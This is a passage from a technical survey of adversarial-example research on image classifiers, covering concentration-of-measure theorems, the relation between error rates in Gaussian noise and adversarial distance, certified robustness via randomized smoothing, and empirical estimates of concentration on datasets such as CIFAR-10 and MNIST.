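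Shafahi and colleagues define a class by its density and do not say what the true label of a perturbed image is, so their setup allows even a perfect classifier to count as vulnerable. This happens when the task is to separate dark images from bright ones. A typical image of static lies within 0.2 of the boundary, much as a typical point on a high-dimensional sphere lies near the equator. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write that the theorem makes adversarial examples inevitable even for perfect classifiers. That is true only under definitions that can count a correct answer as a failure. It does not hold under the error-region definition that Diochnos and colleagues prefer.

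If small perturbations don't change what a photograph shows, then photographs must violate one of the theorem's conditions, as with Fawzi and colleagues' result. Either cats occupy more than half of the cube, which can be true of only one class, or their U is so large that the bound is vacuous. So when the bound is not vacuous for a class that truly fills at most half of the cube, some images near its members really do belong to another class. The theorem therefore can't prove that classifiers must make mistakes that people would not.

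The theorem can also be used in reverse, to infer something about images from how robust human judgments are. If people are right that at least half of the cat pictures in CIFAR-10 format would still show cats after any perturbation of length 10, then U for cats must be nearly 10¹³⁸ or larger. Fawzi and colleagues drew the same kind of inference about smooth generators, as did *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018).

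The objection also applies to other theorems about changes of prediction. In an appendix, Mahloujifar and colleagues prove one for every normal Lévy family. If no label covers more than 99% of the inputs, and distances are scaled so that typical ones are about 1, a perturbation of order 1/√n can change the classifier's answer on 99% of the inputs. This theorem also doesn't require the classifier to make any errors, so it applies even to the correct labelling.

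Dai and Gifford accept the consequence and apply their theorem to people. They imagine a person who looks at images and gives each one a label, or no label if it shows nothing recognisable. A computer stores the answers, so the same image always gets the same label. If at least half of all possible images look like static and get no label, the labelled images satisfy the theorem's condition. A small perturbation must then be enough to turn most labelled images into unlabelled ones.

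Most of the images in question are nothing like photographs, which makes this less absurd than it sounds. A person who can just make out a parachute in static will label the image "parachute", and there are vastly more images of that kind than clear pictures of parachutes. Small changes can also add meaning. Dai and Gifford draw the outline of a parachute over a photograph and over random static, and it is easy to see in both, although it alters few pixels. (A line drawing can be a large change in ℓ2 distance, so it doesn't explain the limits that hold for that distance.) Dai and Gifford conclude that a vision system that sees as people do should not be robust to every small perturbation, because it ought to notice the parachute.

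## 2019: errors in random noise and the distance to the nearest error

Nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs, so the theorems of 2018 had to assume one. The distribution of random noise is known because the experimenter chooses it. In 2019 a group at Google Brain, including Gilmer from the work on concentric spheres, used noise to argue that adversarial examples are about as close to photographs as one should expect, given how often classifiers fail on noisy copies. The argument builds on earlier comparisons between random and worst-case perturbations.

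### Why random noise has to be so much longer

Suppose a flat boundary passes at distance r from an image. An attacker who knows the right direction can cross it with a perturbation of length r. A random unit vector in n dimensions typically has a component of only about 1/√n along that direction, so random noise needs a length of about r√n to cross the boundary. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the noise must be about 388 times as long as the attacker's perturbation.

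*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had already distinguished the two kinds of robustness. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that the factor of √n also holds, up to constants, for boundaries that curve slightly. It also showed that an attacker who can freely combine m random directions needs a perturbation about √(n/m) times as long as the shortest one available in any direction. An attacker who controls a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about 10 times as long as the shortest.

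They checked this prediction on four networks, with 1,000 images each. With 1% of the dimensions, the measured ratio was on average 4% to 10% above the predicted factor of 10. In a less formal demonstration, they built a perturbation entirely from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". It was invisible in the photograph but caused a network to classify the image as "pineapple".

The proof requires a very flat boundary. When m is large, the radius of curvature must be at least about 5n/m times the distance from the image to the boundary. The researchers couldn't measure this curvature in high dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked nearly straight except where three classes met. The accurate predictions are better evidence of flatness than the slices, because a random slice can miss sharp bends in other directions. *Robustness of classifiers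 to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including sparse noise and Gaussian noise with correlated entries.

### From an error rate to a distance

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) reversed the comparison by starting from how often a classifier fails in noise and asking how close the nearest error should be.

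Take a correctly classified image x and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry. Assume that the noise doesn't change what the image shows, so any other label is an error. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance r, only the part of the noise that points towards it matters. That part is a single normal number with standard deviation σ, and an error occurs when it exceeds r. The error rate in noise is therefore Φ(−r/σ), which gives

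distance = −σΦ⁻¹(error rate in noise).

For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the distance to the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23. The noise vector has a length of about 39, so the nearest error is 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. The noise shifts a typical entry by about 25 steps out of 255. An attacker could cover the distance of 0.23 by changing about 3,500 of the 150,528 entries by one step each.

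The dimension n does not appear in the formula and affects only the length of the noise, which grows like σ√n. For a CIFAR-10 image that length is 5.5, so the same error is 24 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is.

### What is proved and what is measured

Real boundaries aren't exactly flat, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a bound for boundaries of any shape. It applies exactly, whatever the distribution of photographs, because the noisy copies of x form a Gaussian distribution centred on x. If a classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This is the same expression as before, but it now holds as a bound for every classifier, and the distance is from a noisy copy instead of from x.

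The theorem implies nothing about the distance from the clean photograph x to the nearest error. A classifier could label every image within 38.96 of x correctly and every image beyond that wrongly. With σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies would fall outside this ball. A typical noisy copy would be only 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, but x would be 38.96 from one. An error could also be much closer to x than the formula predicts, if it lies in a region so thin that noise almost never lands there.

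Ford and colleagues therefore tested whether clean images follow the formula. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used networks trained ordinarily and networks trained on noisy images. On CIFAR-10 they also used an adversarially trained network. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated small steps towards a wrong answer while staying within a set distance of the image. Most images lay close to the line that the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

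Two images illustrate the scatter. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.04, the network labelled 0.21% of noisy copies "frog". The formula predicts the nearest such error at 0.11 (the paper prints 0.081), and the attack found one at 0.159. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda with σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". The predicted distance was 0.246 and the measured distance was 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error labelled "indri" at 0.024. A half-space at that distance would contain 38% of the noisy copies.

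In a separate test of the theorem, they drew 1,000 noisy copies of each image and searched for the error nearest to each copy. For all five networks, the median distance was already close to the maximum the theorem allows for the network's error rate in noise. A training method therefore could not have moved errors much farther from noisy images without also reducing that error rate. Similarly, the networks trained on the concentric spheres could not have had errors much farther away without becoming more accurate.

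A flat boundary and an ordinary error rate in noise are enough to explain most adversarial examples, but they don't show that adversarial examples are inevitable. The formula and the theorem don't apply to a classifier that makes no errors in noise, and the argument doesn't rule out such a classifier. However, with σ = 0.6, the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ before the predicted distance to the nearest error exceeds 5. Ford and colleagues found that even the most damaging changes of that length to an ImageNet photograph were barely visible.

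### Noise as a test of defences

If the two kinds of robustness are linked, training for one should improve the other. Adversarial training let CIFAR-10 networks tolerate more noise, and training on noisy images increased the distance to the nearest error, though less than adversarial training did. The table shows the percentage of altered CIFAR-10 images that each network classified correctly, averaged over five levels of severity. The noise-trained network was trained with σ up to 0.1.

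| Type of alteration | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all types | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3 | 82.1 | 74.2 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |

Both methods greatly improved robustness to noise but reduced robustness to fog and changes in contrast. The link therefore applies to noise and small perturbations, not to robustness in general.

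Training on noise doesn't eliminate errors in noise either. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. For another network, trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images still had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000. By the formula, each of those images should have an error within a distance of 0.31.

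Ford and colleagues advised anyone who proposes a defence to test it on noisy images. They examined several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing. These defences had worked mainly by making the gradients useless to an attacker, without moving the errors farther from the images. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so this quick test would have exposed the problem before anyone designed a stronger attack.

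The test can also reject a defence that works. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small ℓ∞ changes, apparently because it had learned to round each pixel to black or white. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it was 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Setting random pixels to black or white reduced its accuracy to 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. Rounding makes the boundary far from flat, so the formula does not apply.

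### Randomized smoothing

The same geometry can provide a guarantee. In randomized smoothing, one takes any classifier f and builds a new one, g, which labels an image by a vote. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs f on each, and returns the most common label. Lécuyer and colleagues had proved a guarantee for this method, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the best possible one. If f gives the most common label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no perturbation shorter than

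R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the answer of g.

With two classes, the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). A base classifier f that is right on 99% of noisy copies at σ = 0.5 therefore gives a radius of 1.16. Ford and colleagues' formula gives the same number for a 1% error rate, but their number is an estimate of the distance from the image to the nearest error of f, while the radius is a guaranteed minimum distance for g.

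To prove it, suppose an attacker moves the image by δ, so that the noisy copies centre on a different point. Among all f with the same p_A, the probability of the original label falls the most when f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. It then falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For a perturbation larger than R, some f with the same probabilities would change g's label, so the probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

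In practice, one has to estimate p_A from samples, which limits the radius. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of a wrong guarantee. Even if f gives every copy the same label, p_A could be as low as 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed 3.8σ. Raising that limit to 5σ would take about 24 million copies, and 100,000 copies already took 110 seconds for a single ImageNet photograph.

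The results for ImageNet, using the best of several noise levels for each radius, were:

| ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with a guarantee | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Correct without an attack | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |

In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had made work on full-size ImageNet photographs. A radius of 1.0 allows a change of 8 steps to about 1,000 entries, less than 1% of the total. Larger radii require more noise, which hides more of the picture and reduces accuracy even without an attack. These figures predate the guarantees for classifiers built from diffusion models.

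### Why the guarantee weakens for ℓ∞

Changing every entry by t produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length t√n, so an ℓ2 radius of R covers ℓ∞ changes only up to R/√n. To cover the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, R must be about 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Since R can't exceed 3.8σ with 100,000 samples, σ would have to be at least 0.46 for CIFAR-10 and 3.2 for the photograph. A σ of 3.2 is more than three times the full range from black to white, so the noise would hide almost all of the picture.

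Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that other kinds of noise do little better, as long as the noise is independent and identically distributed across entries. Their proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all entries. The noise changes that sum by about σ√n, because positive and negative values mostly cancel. An attacker who adds t to every entry changes it by tn, because nothing cancels. A value of t around σ/√n is therefore enough to match the noise and change the vote.

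When the top label has 99% probability and the runner-up has 1%, their limit is only about three times the ℓ∞ radius that Gaussian noise already guarantees. Noise drawn uniformly from a cube guarantees a smaller ℓ∞ radius, which shrinks like 1/n. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reached a similar conclusion for any smoothing method that uses only the probability of a correct answer under noise.

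These limits apply to what one can prove from the label probabilities alone. A particular smoothed classifier may be more robust than its guarantee, and further information about f can improve the guarantee. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) analyses this approach. However, one method that computes many more statistics of f was about 100 times slower than ordinary smoothing.

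*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a bound by Wu and colleagues in which the ℓ2 radius is at most 5/√n times the radius of a ball that contains slightly more than a share p_A of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius is close to σ√n, so the factors of √n cancel and the limit is about 5σ in any high dimension. The ℓ2 radius shrinks with n only if the total length of the noise can't grow.

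### From an accurate classifier to a robust one

Smoothing guarantees a stable answer, but that answer may be wrong. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, by Głuch and Urbanke, gives an example in the plane. The two classes are discs of radius 1, with centres 4 apart. The base classifier labels the left disc correctly and assigns everything else to the right-hand class, so it makes no errors on the data. But if σ is 1.48 or more, the right-hand class wins the vote everywhere, so half of the data get the wrong label. In high dimensions, a classifier's error rate can be exponentially small and still rise to at least 25% after smoothing, because one small region of errors can influence the vote at very many distant points.

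Głuch and Urbanke propose cutting the input space at random into cells whose diameter is smaller than the gap between the classes. Each cell gets a single label, chosen by majority vote of the original classifier f's predictions on the data inside it. Since no cell contains data from both classes, a cell gets the wrong label only if f is wrong about at least half of the data in it. The new classifier's error rate is therefore at most twice that of f. An attacker can change the answer only by moving an input into another cell, so inputs far from the edge of their cell are safe from small perturbations.

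In high dimensions, most of a cell lies near its edge. With the best of these partitions, the share of inputs within ε of an edge is at most on the order of nε divided by the cell's diameter, where n is the number of dimensions. To keep that share small, ε has to be much less than 1/n of the gap between the classes. If the data lie on a smooth surface with few dimensions, the surface's dimension replaces n. If the attacker doesn't know how the space was cut, √n replaces n.

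On the concentric spheres, the method tolerates perturbations on the order of 1/n. The analysis suggests that this is nearly the best possible for a classifier with the same error rate, because it assumes that expanding a cap by ε multiplies its measure by about (1 + ε)ⁿ. That growth rate is much too fast for ordinary error rates. In 500 dimensions, it implies that a cap has to expand by 0.005 to grow from 1% of the sphere to 10%, whereas the normal approximation from *Adversarial Spheres* gives 0.047. The best possible distance is on the order of 1/√n, so at a fixed error rate the method falls short by a factor of about √n.

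It also requires enough unlabelled data to hold a vote in every cell that matters, and the number of cells can be huge. Głuch and Urbanke present it mainly as a conceptual result that one can convert accuracy into some robustness when the classes are well separated, with a loss that depends on the dimension.

### Classifiers that look stable in noise

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, reported results that seem to conflict with those of Ford and colleagues. Where possible, they found a small adversarial perturbation for each image, and then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to several times as long. Each CIFAR-10 network separated two classes, and each ImageNet network separated a thousand. The last two rows give the percentage of vulnerable test images that were also misclassified under at least one random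 perturbation.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable to the attack | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| Fooled by noise up to 5 times as long | 2.6% | – | – |
| Fooled by noise up to 10 times as long | 41% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

So a network can withstand thousands of large random changes to a photograph and still fail on a small deliberate one. Sutton and colleagues prove that this is normal near a flat boundary. If the boundary is at distance ε and the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius δ, the chance of crossing is at most

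½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2),

which shrinks exponentially with n when the ratio of δ to ε is fixed.

This agrees with the formula of Ford and colleagues, which predicts almost no errors from noise this short. To cause errors 1% of the time, the noise must be 24 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation for a CIFAR-10 image and 167 times as long for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. If it is only 10 times as long, the predicted error rates are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻³²⁹ respectively, and the second is too low to detect with any practical number of samples. Both groups study the same geometry, but Ford and colleagues increase the noise until errors become common, while the other group keeps it within a modest multiple of the adversarial perturbation.

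The CIFAR-10 networks failed more often than they would with a flat boundary, since at an error rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ almost no image should fail in 2,000 trials. The attack may explain this, because it searched along a single direction and so could overestimate the distance to the boundary. If the true distance was about 60% of the measured one, noise 10 times as long as the measured distance would expose an error in about half of the images.

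Sutton and colleagues also trace the effect to the margin between the data and the boundary. In one of their models, each class fills half of a ball. If the flat faces touch, random noise causes errors at a roughly constant rate however large n becomes. If there is even a small fixed gap between the faces, the rate falls exponentially as n grows, so random testing rarely reveals the weakness, though it remains.

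They conclude that defences and certificates based on random noise need exponentially many samples in high dimensions. This conclusion is too strong for randomized smoothing. The number of samples grows exponentially when the length of the noise is a fixed multiple of ε, but smoothing fixes σ, so the length grows like σ√n. Substituting δ = σ√n into their bound gives about ½e^(−ε²/(2σ²)), which does not depend on n. The number of samples needed to certify a radius depends on the ratio of the radius to σ, and 100,000 samples are enough to certify a radius of 3.8σ in any dimension. High dimensions still make smoothing difficult, because an ℓ∞ guarantee needs so much noise that it obscures the images.

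Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moderately improved adversarial robustness, but Sutton and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it did not significantly reduce vulnerability and greatly reduced accuracy. Part of the difference may come from how they measured robustness. Sutton and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if any perturbation up to length 5 along the attack direction fooled the network. Typical successful attacks had lengths of only 0.4 to 1.5, so training could double those lengths and leave the count almost unchanged. Some of the noise Sutton and colleagues used was also stronger, with a standard deviation of up to about 0.58 per entry, compared with at most 0.4 for the CIFAR-10 networks of Ford and colleagues.

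## 2019 to 2021: measuring concentration from image samples

The argument from noise doesn't depend on how photographs are distributed, so it can't show whether they meet the assumptions of the 2018 theorems. In 2019, two of the researchers who had proved the theorem for concentrated spaces worked with two others to check its assumption on real data. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated the concentration function from images in standard datasets rather than generated ones.

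### Finding the set that expands least

Calculating the concentration function h(α, ε) requires finding the error region E with the smallest ε-expansion among all those with μ(E) ≥ α. The researchers set α to 1% for MNIST and 5% for CIFAR-10, near the error rates of the best classifiers.

Nobody can solve this problem directly, because the distribution μ is unknown and there are far too many sets to try. One could replace μ(E) with the share of sample images that fall in E, but searching every set would give a meaningless answer. Two different photographs nearly always differ by more than 8/255 in at least one entry, so if E consists of just 5% of the sample images, its ε-expansion contains hardly any of the others. The estimate would be about 5%, the lowest possible value, for almost any collection of photographs. But this set contains practically none of the images outside the sample, so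 its true measure is far below the required 5%.

Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore search only among simple sets, such as unions of a few boxes, which can't be fitted to an arbitrary selection of images.

### Bounding the sampling error

Suppose the sample has m images. Let φ be an upper bound on the probability that, for some set in the family G, the sample share differs from the true measure by δ or more. Learning theory supplies such bounds for families with few adjustable parameters. Estimating concentration also requires a bound φ_ε of the same kind for the expansions of the sets. Let h_G(α) be the smallest true expansion of any set in G with measure at least α, and let ĥ_G(α) be the corresponding value on the sample. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2(φ + φ_ε),

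h_G(α − δ) − δ ≤ ĥ_G(α) ≤ h_G(α + δ) + δ.

To prove the first inequality, take the set in the search whose expansion has the smallest sample share. Its true measure is at least α − δ, so its expansion has true measure at least h_G(α − δ) and sample share at least h_G(α − δ) − δ. For the second inequality, take the set whose expansion has the smallest true measure among those of true measure at least α + δ. This set contains at least a share α of the sample, so it is included in the search, and the sample share of its expansion exceeds the expansion's true measure by at most δ.

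Some families of sets look suitable but don't qualify, because their expansions must be controlled too. For example, bounds exist for the sets that a neural network of a given size can define, but nobody knew of any for the expansions of those sets. The researchers tried these sets anyway and found a large gap between results on training and test images.

A fixed family may not contain the set that expands least, however large the sample is, so a second theorem lets the family grow with the sample. If T measures the family's complexity, the estimate converges to h(α, ε) with probability 1 as T grows, provided that the best set in the family comes arbitrarily close to the true minimum, δ shrinks to zero, the failure probabilities φ and φ_ε each have a finite sum over all T, and h doesn't jump at α. The finite sums imply that the inequalities above fail only finitely many times. After the last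 failure, the estimate lies between two values that both approach h(α, ε). For unions of T boxes or balls, a sample of T⁴ images is large enough.

This result holds in the limit and guarantees nothing for a dataset of ordinary size. With 40 boxes in 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 images, the proof's bound on the failure probability is far above 1. In practice, the researchers used an algorithm to choose a set from the training images, then estimated the true measure of the set's expansion from the share of separate test images that fell inside it. They also used the test images to choose the number of boxes, which makes their figures slightly too low.

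### Boxes for ℓ∞ and balls for ℓ2

If an error region contains even a small part of a dense cluster of images, its expansion soon covers the whole cluster. The algorithm for ℓ∞ therefore draws boxes (hyperrectangles) around the dense clusters and places all the errors outside them:

1. For each training image, find the distance to its 50th nearest neighbour, measured by the sum of the absolute changes to all entries. Keep the share q of images for which this distance is smallest.
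2. Sort these images into T clusters, and draw the smallest box around the centre of each cluster that contains all of its images.
3. Extend every box by ε on all sides. The error region is everything outside the extended boxes.
4. Adjust q until the error region contains just over a share α of the images.

No point in an original box is within ε of an error, so the adversarial risk is at most the share of images outside those boxes. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the best result came from 40 boxes around the densest 73% of the images. More boxes improved the result on training images but worsened it on test images.

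For ℓ2, the error region is itself a union of balls, each centred on a training image. The algorithm places the balls one at a time, choosing the centre and radius for which expanding the ball adds the fewest images beyond those the ball already covers. Because it optimises each step separately, the resulting union may not be the best possible.

### The first estimates

The table gives results on test images. The fourth column is the share of images in the error region. The last column is the share in that region's expansion, which estimates the lowest possible adversarial risk.

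| Dataset | α | Limit on perturbation | Error region | After expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| | | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| | | ℓ2, 4.74 | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 5.9% | 11.6% |
| | | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 6.1% | 18.9% |
| | | ℓ2, 4.74 | 5.2% | 20.1% |
| SVHN | 5% | ℓ∞, 0.01 | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| | | ℓ∞, 0.03 | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| | | ℓ2, 0.94 | 7.6% | 8.9% |
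| CIFAR-10 | 5% | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 5.7% | 8.1% |
| | | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| | | ℓ2, 0.98 | 5.1% | 6.6% |

Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothes. The SVHN regions covered about 5% of the training images but 7% to 9% of the test images, a sign that the boxes and balls fitted the training images too closely.

The researchers also tried the kind of half-space that Gilmer and colleagues had found for digits. On MNIST, the balls were clearly better because they grew less. At an ℓ2 distance of 4.74, the half-space grew from 1.2% to 23.4%, while the balls reached 10.1%. On CIFAR-10, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

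To compare these estimates with trained networks, Mahloujifar and colleagues repeated the search for each of the most robust networks of the time, setting α close to that network's error rate. The adversarial risks reported for the networks are the success rates of published attacks, so the true risks may be higher.

| Setting | Network: clean error | Network: under attack | Error region | After expansion |
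|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 1.2% | 10.7% | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.5 | 1.0% | 20.0% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 12.7% | 53.0% | 14.2% | 29.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the network that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples had an adversarial risk 24 points higher than the estimate, even though its clean error was slightly lower. On MNIST under ℓ∞ attack the gap was small, and Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that the network was close to the best possible robustness. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a better search might find a set that expands much less, as one did two years later.

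### The direction of the inference

Any set that a search finds gives an upper bound on h, because the least-expanding set can't expand more than that set does. The CIFAR-10 region that grows from 5.9% to 18.1% therefore proves, up to sampling error, that concentration alone doesn't force a classifier with a 5.9% error rate to have an adversarial risk above 18.1%. It doesn't give a lower bound on any classifier's risk. But one caption in the 2019 paper describes the figures as estimated lower bounds for existing classifiers, which would be right only if the search had found the least-expanding set.

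Mathematically, for each of these sets there is a classifier that mislabels every image in the set and no others. But writing down this classifier requires knowing the correct label of every possible image, and the researchers acknowledge that learning it from examples may be infeasible.

Zhang and Evans illustrate the difficulty with two normally distributed classes of equal size and spread, where the true label depends on which centre is nearer. For a small α, the set that expands least is a half-space on the side of one class farthest from the other. All inputs in or near this half-space have the same label, so even a crude method such as copying the label of the nearest training example would classify them correctly. A trained classifier makes its errors near the boundary between the classes, where the two overlap.

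The difference can be large. Suppose the centres are four standard deviations apart and the classifier errs on 1% of inputs. If all the errors are at the far end of one class, a perturbation of half a standard deviation raises the risk to 3.0%. If they come from a slightly misplaced boundary, the same perturbation raises it to about 7.5%. The concentration function gives only the first figure, and shuffling all the labels would not change it. Zhang and Evans later developed an estimate that takes the labels into account.

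### Half-spaces for any distance

Prescott and colleagues (2021), who included Zhang and Evans, replaced the boxes and balls with half-spaces. Half-spaces are the sets that expand least in Gaussian space under ℓ2 distance, and the researchers extended that inequality to other distances and to normal distributions whose entries have different variances or depend on one another. If Σ is the covariance matrix, then for any ℓp distance with p ≥ 2, including ℓ∞,

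μ(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(E)) + ε/s),

where s is the largest factor by which the matrix Σ^(1/2) can stretch the ℓp length of a vector.

The proof starts with vectors whose entries are independent standard normals. When p ≥ 2, a vector's ℓp length is at most its ℓ2 length, so the ℓp expansion of a set contains its ℓ2 expansion, and the original inequality applies. Multiplying by Σ^(1/2) then gives the vectors the desired covariance and stretches distances by a factor of at most s.

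Half-spaces attain this bound in at least two cases. For ℓ2 distance, the best half-space has its boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the data vary most. For ℓ∞ distance and independent entries of equal variance, the best half-space is defined by a threshold on a single entry. In other cases, it is generally hard to tell whether any set attains the bound.

Half-spaces are also convenient to work with. If a half-space consists of the points z with w·z + b ≤ 0, a point x outside it is at an ℓ∞ distance of

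(w·x + b) / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

For ℓ2, the denominator is the ordinary length of w. The expansion of a half-space is thus another half-space, which can be measured exactly by counting images. Half-spaces also have far fewer adjustable parameters than a union of T boxes, so the theoretical sample size falls by a factor of about T log T. It is still impractical, because under the bound in the proof, limiting δ to 1% for CIFAR-10 would take more than 20 billion images. These estimates therefore also rely on test images.

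Prescott and colleagues divide the error of such an estimate into three parts. The family of sets being searched may not contain the best set, the sample may misrepresent the distribution, and the search may miss the best set in the family. A richer family reduces the first part but usually increases the other two. Half-spaces are a very restricted family, so the method relies on some half-space being nearly as good as the best set.

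### Searching for a direction

A half-space expands slowly if the images vary a lot along w compared with how far the attacker can move them along w. Under ℓ∞, the attacker can move an image by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. If w has length 1 and depends on a single entry, that sum is 1. If w is spread evenly over 3,072 entries, as it is for average brightness, the sum is 55. For the second half-space to expand as slowly as the first, the images would have to vary 55 times as much along w as along a single entry, which happens only if all the entries rise and fall together.

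By standard deviation alone, the single entry that varies most is always at least as good a direction as any other. But when α is 1% or 5%, the result depends on the tail of the distribution, where a mixture of entries may do better. The algorithm therefore tries many directions between a mixture and a single entry. It computes the principal components of the training images and raises the entries of each component to successively higher powers, keeping their signs, so that the largest entries increasingly dominate. For each direction, it places the boundary so that a share α of the images lies beyond it, measures how much that half-space expands, and keeps the half-space that expands least overall.

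### From 18% to 6%

The first test used 30,000 random vectors with 784 independent standard normal entries, a distribution for which the exact minimum is known. For α = 5% and an ℓ∞ distance of 1, that minimum is 25.95%. The half-space method gave 26.4%, while the 2019 method gave 89.8%. For α = 50%, the exact minimum is 84.1%. The half-space method gave 84.2%, while the 2019 method found only sets whose expansions covered everything. The test favours half-spaces, because they are the optimal sets for this distribution, but it shows that the earlier estimates could be far above the true minimum.

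For images there is no exact answer to compare with, but a lower estimate on test images is always better. The table shows the share of test images in the expansion, with α at 1% for MNIST and 5% for the other datasets.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Boxes, 2019 | Half-spaces, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | 18.9% | 8.0% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 10.2% | 5.6% |
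| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

(For Fashion-MNIST, the 2021 paper prints an older figure of 17.46%, which is the 2019 result for training images.)

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the estimated robustness that concentration allows therefore rose from about 82% to nearly 94%. Even an ideal search could raise it little further, because a classifier with a 5% error rate can't be robust on more than 95% of images when misclassified images count as vulnerable. Apart from sampling error, the true limit lies between 94% and 95%, so concentration by itself adds only about one percentage point to the risk. On MNIST at 0.3, the estimated minimum risk is now far below the 10.7% risk of the network that had seemed close to the limit.

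A rough calculation suggests why the figure is so low. Suppose the brightness of one entry is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25, which is about right for CIFAR-10. The brightest 5% of images at that entry form a half-space. Expanding it by 8/255 moves the boundary by an eighth of a standard deviation and raises its measure from 5% to 6.4%, close to the published estimate. The corresponding classifier would misclassify all of the brightest 5% and no other images, and it is hard to imagine a training method that would produce it.

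Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these datasets. The evidence supports this for the risk that concentration makes unavoidable for every classifier. It doesn't rule out Gilmer and colleagues' narrower suggestion that every set of errors a network is likely to make expands quickly. On their conference poster, Mahloujifar and colleagues listed the error regions of practical classifiers as a subject for future work. In their survey of how data affect robustness, Xiong and colleagues report more cautiously that factors other than concentration may contribute to the gap.

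### Photographs compared with static

The ℓ∞ estimates are weaker evidence about photographs than they seem, because random static would give a similar result. The set of the 5% of static images with the lowest first entry grows to only 8.1% of all static images when expanded by 8/255.

The ℓ2 results are a better test. The inequality for the cube implies that any set containing 5% of all static images grows to at least 79% when expanded by an ℓ2 distance of 0.98. In CIFAR-10, the same expansion increased the union of balls only from 5.1% to 6.6%, and the half-space along the direction of greatest variation grew about as little. So at this distance, photographs are far less concentrated than static images.

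Static has a standard deviation of 0.29 along every direction, so a move of 0.98 is more than three standard deviations. Photographs spread widely along a few directions because neighbouring pixels are similar, so a move of 0.98 along one of these directions passes few other images.

### Larger images

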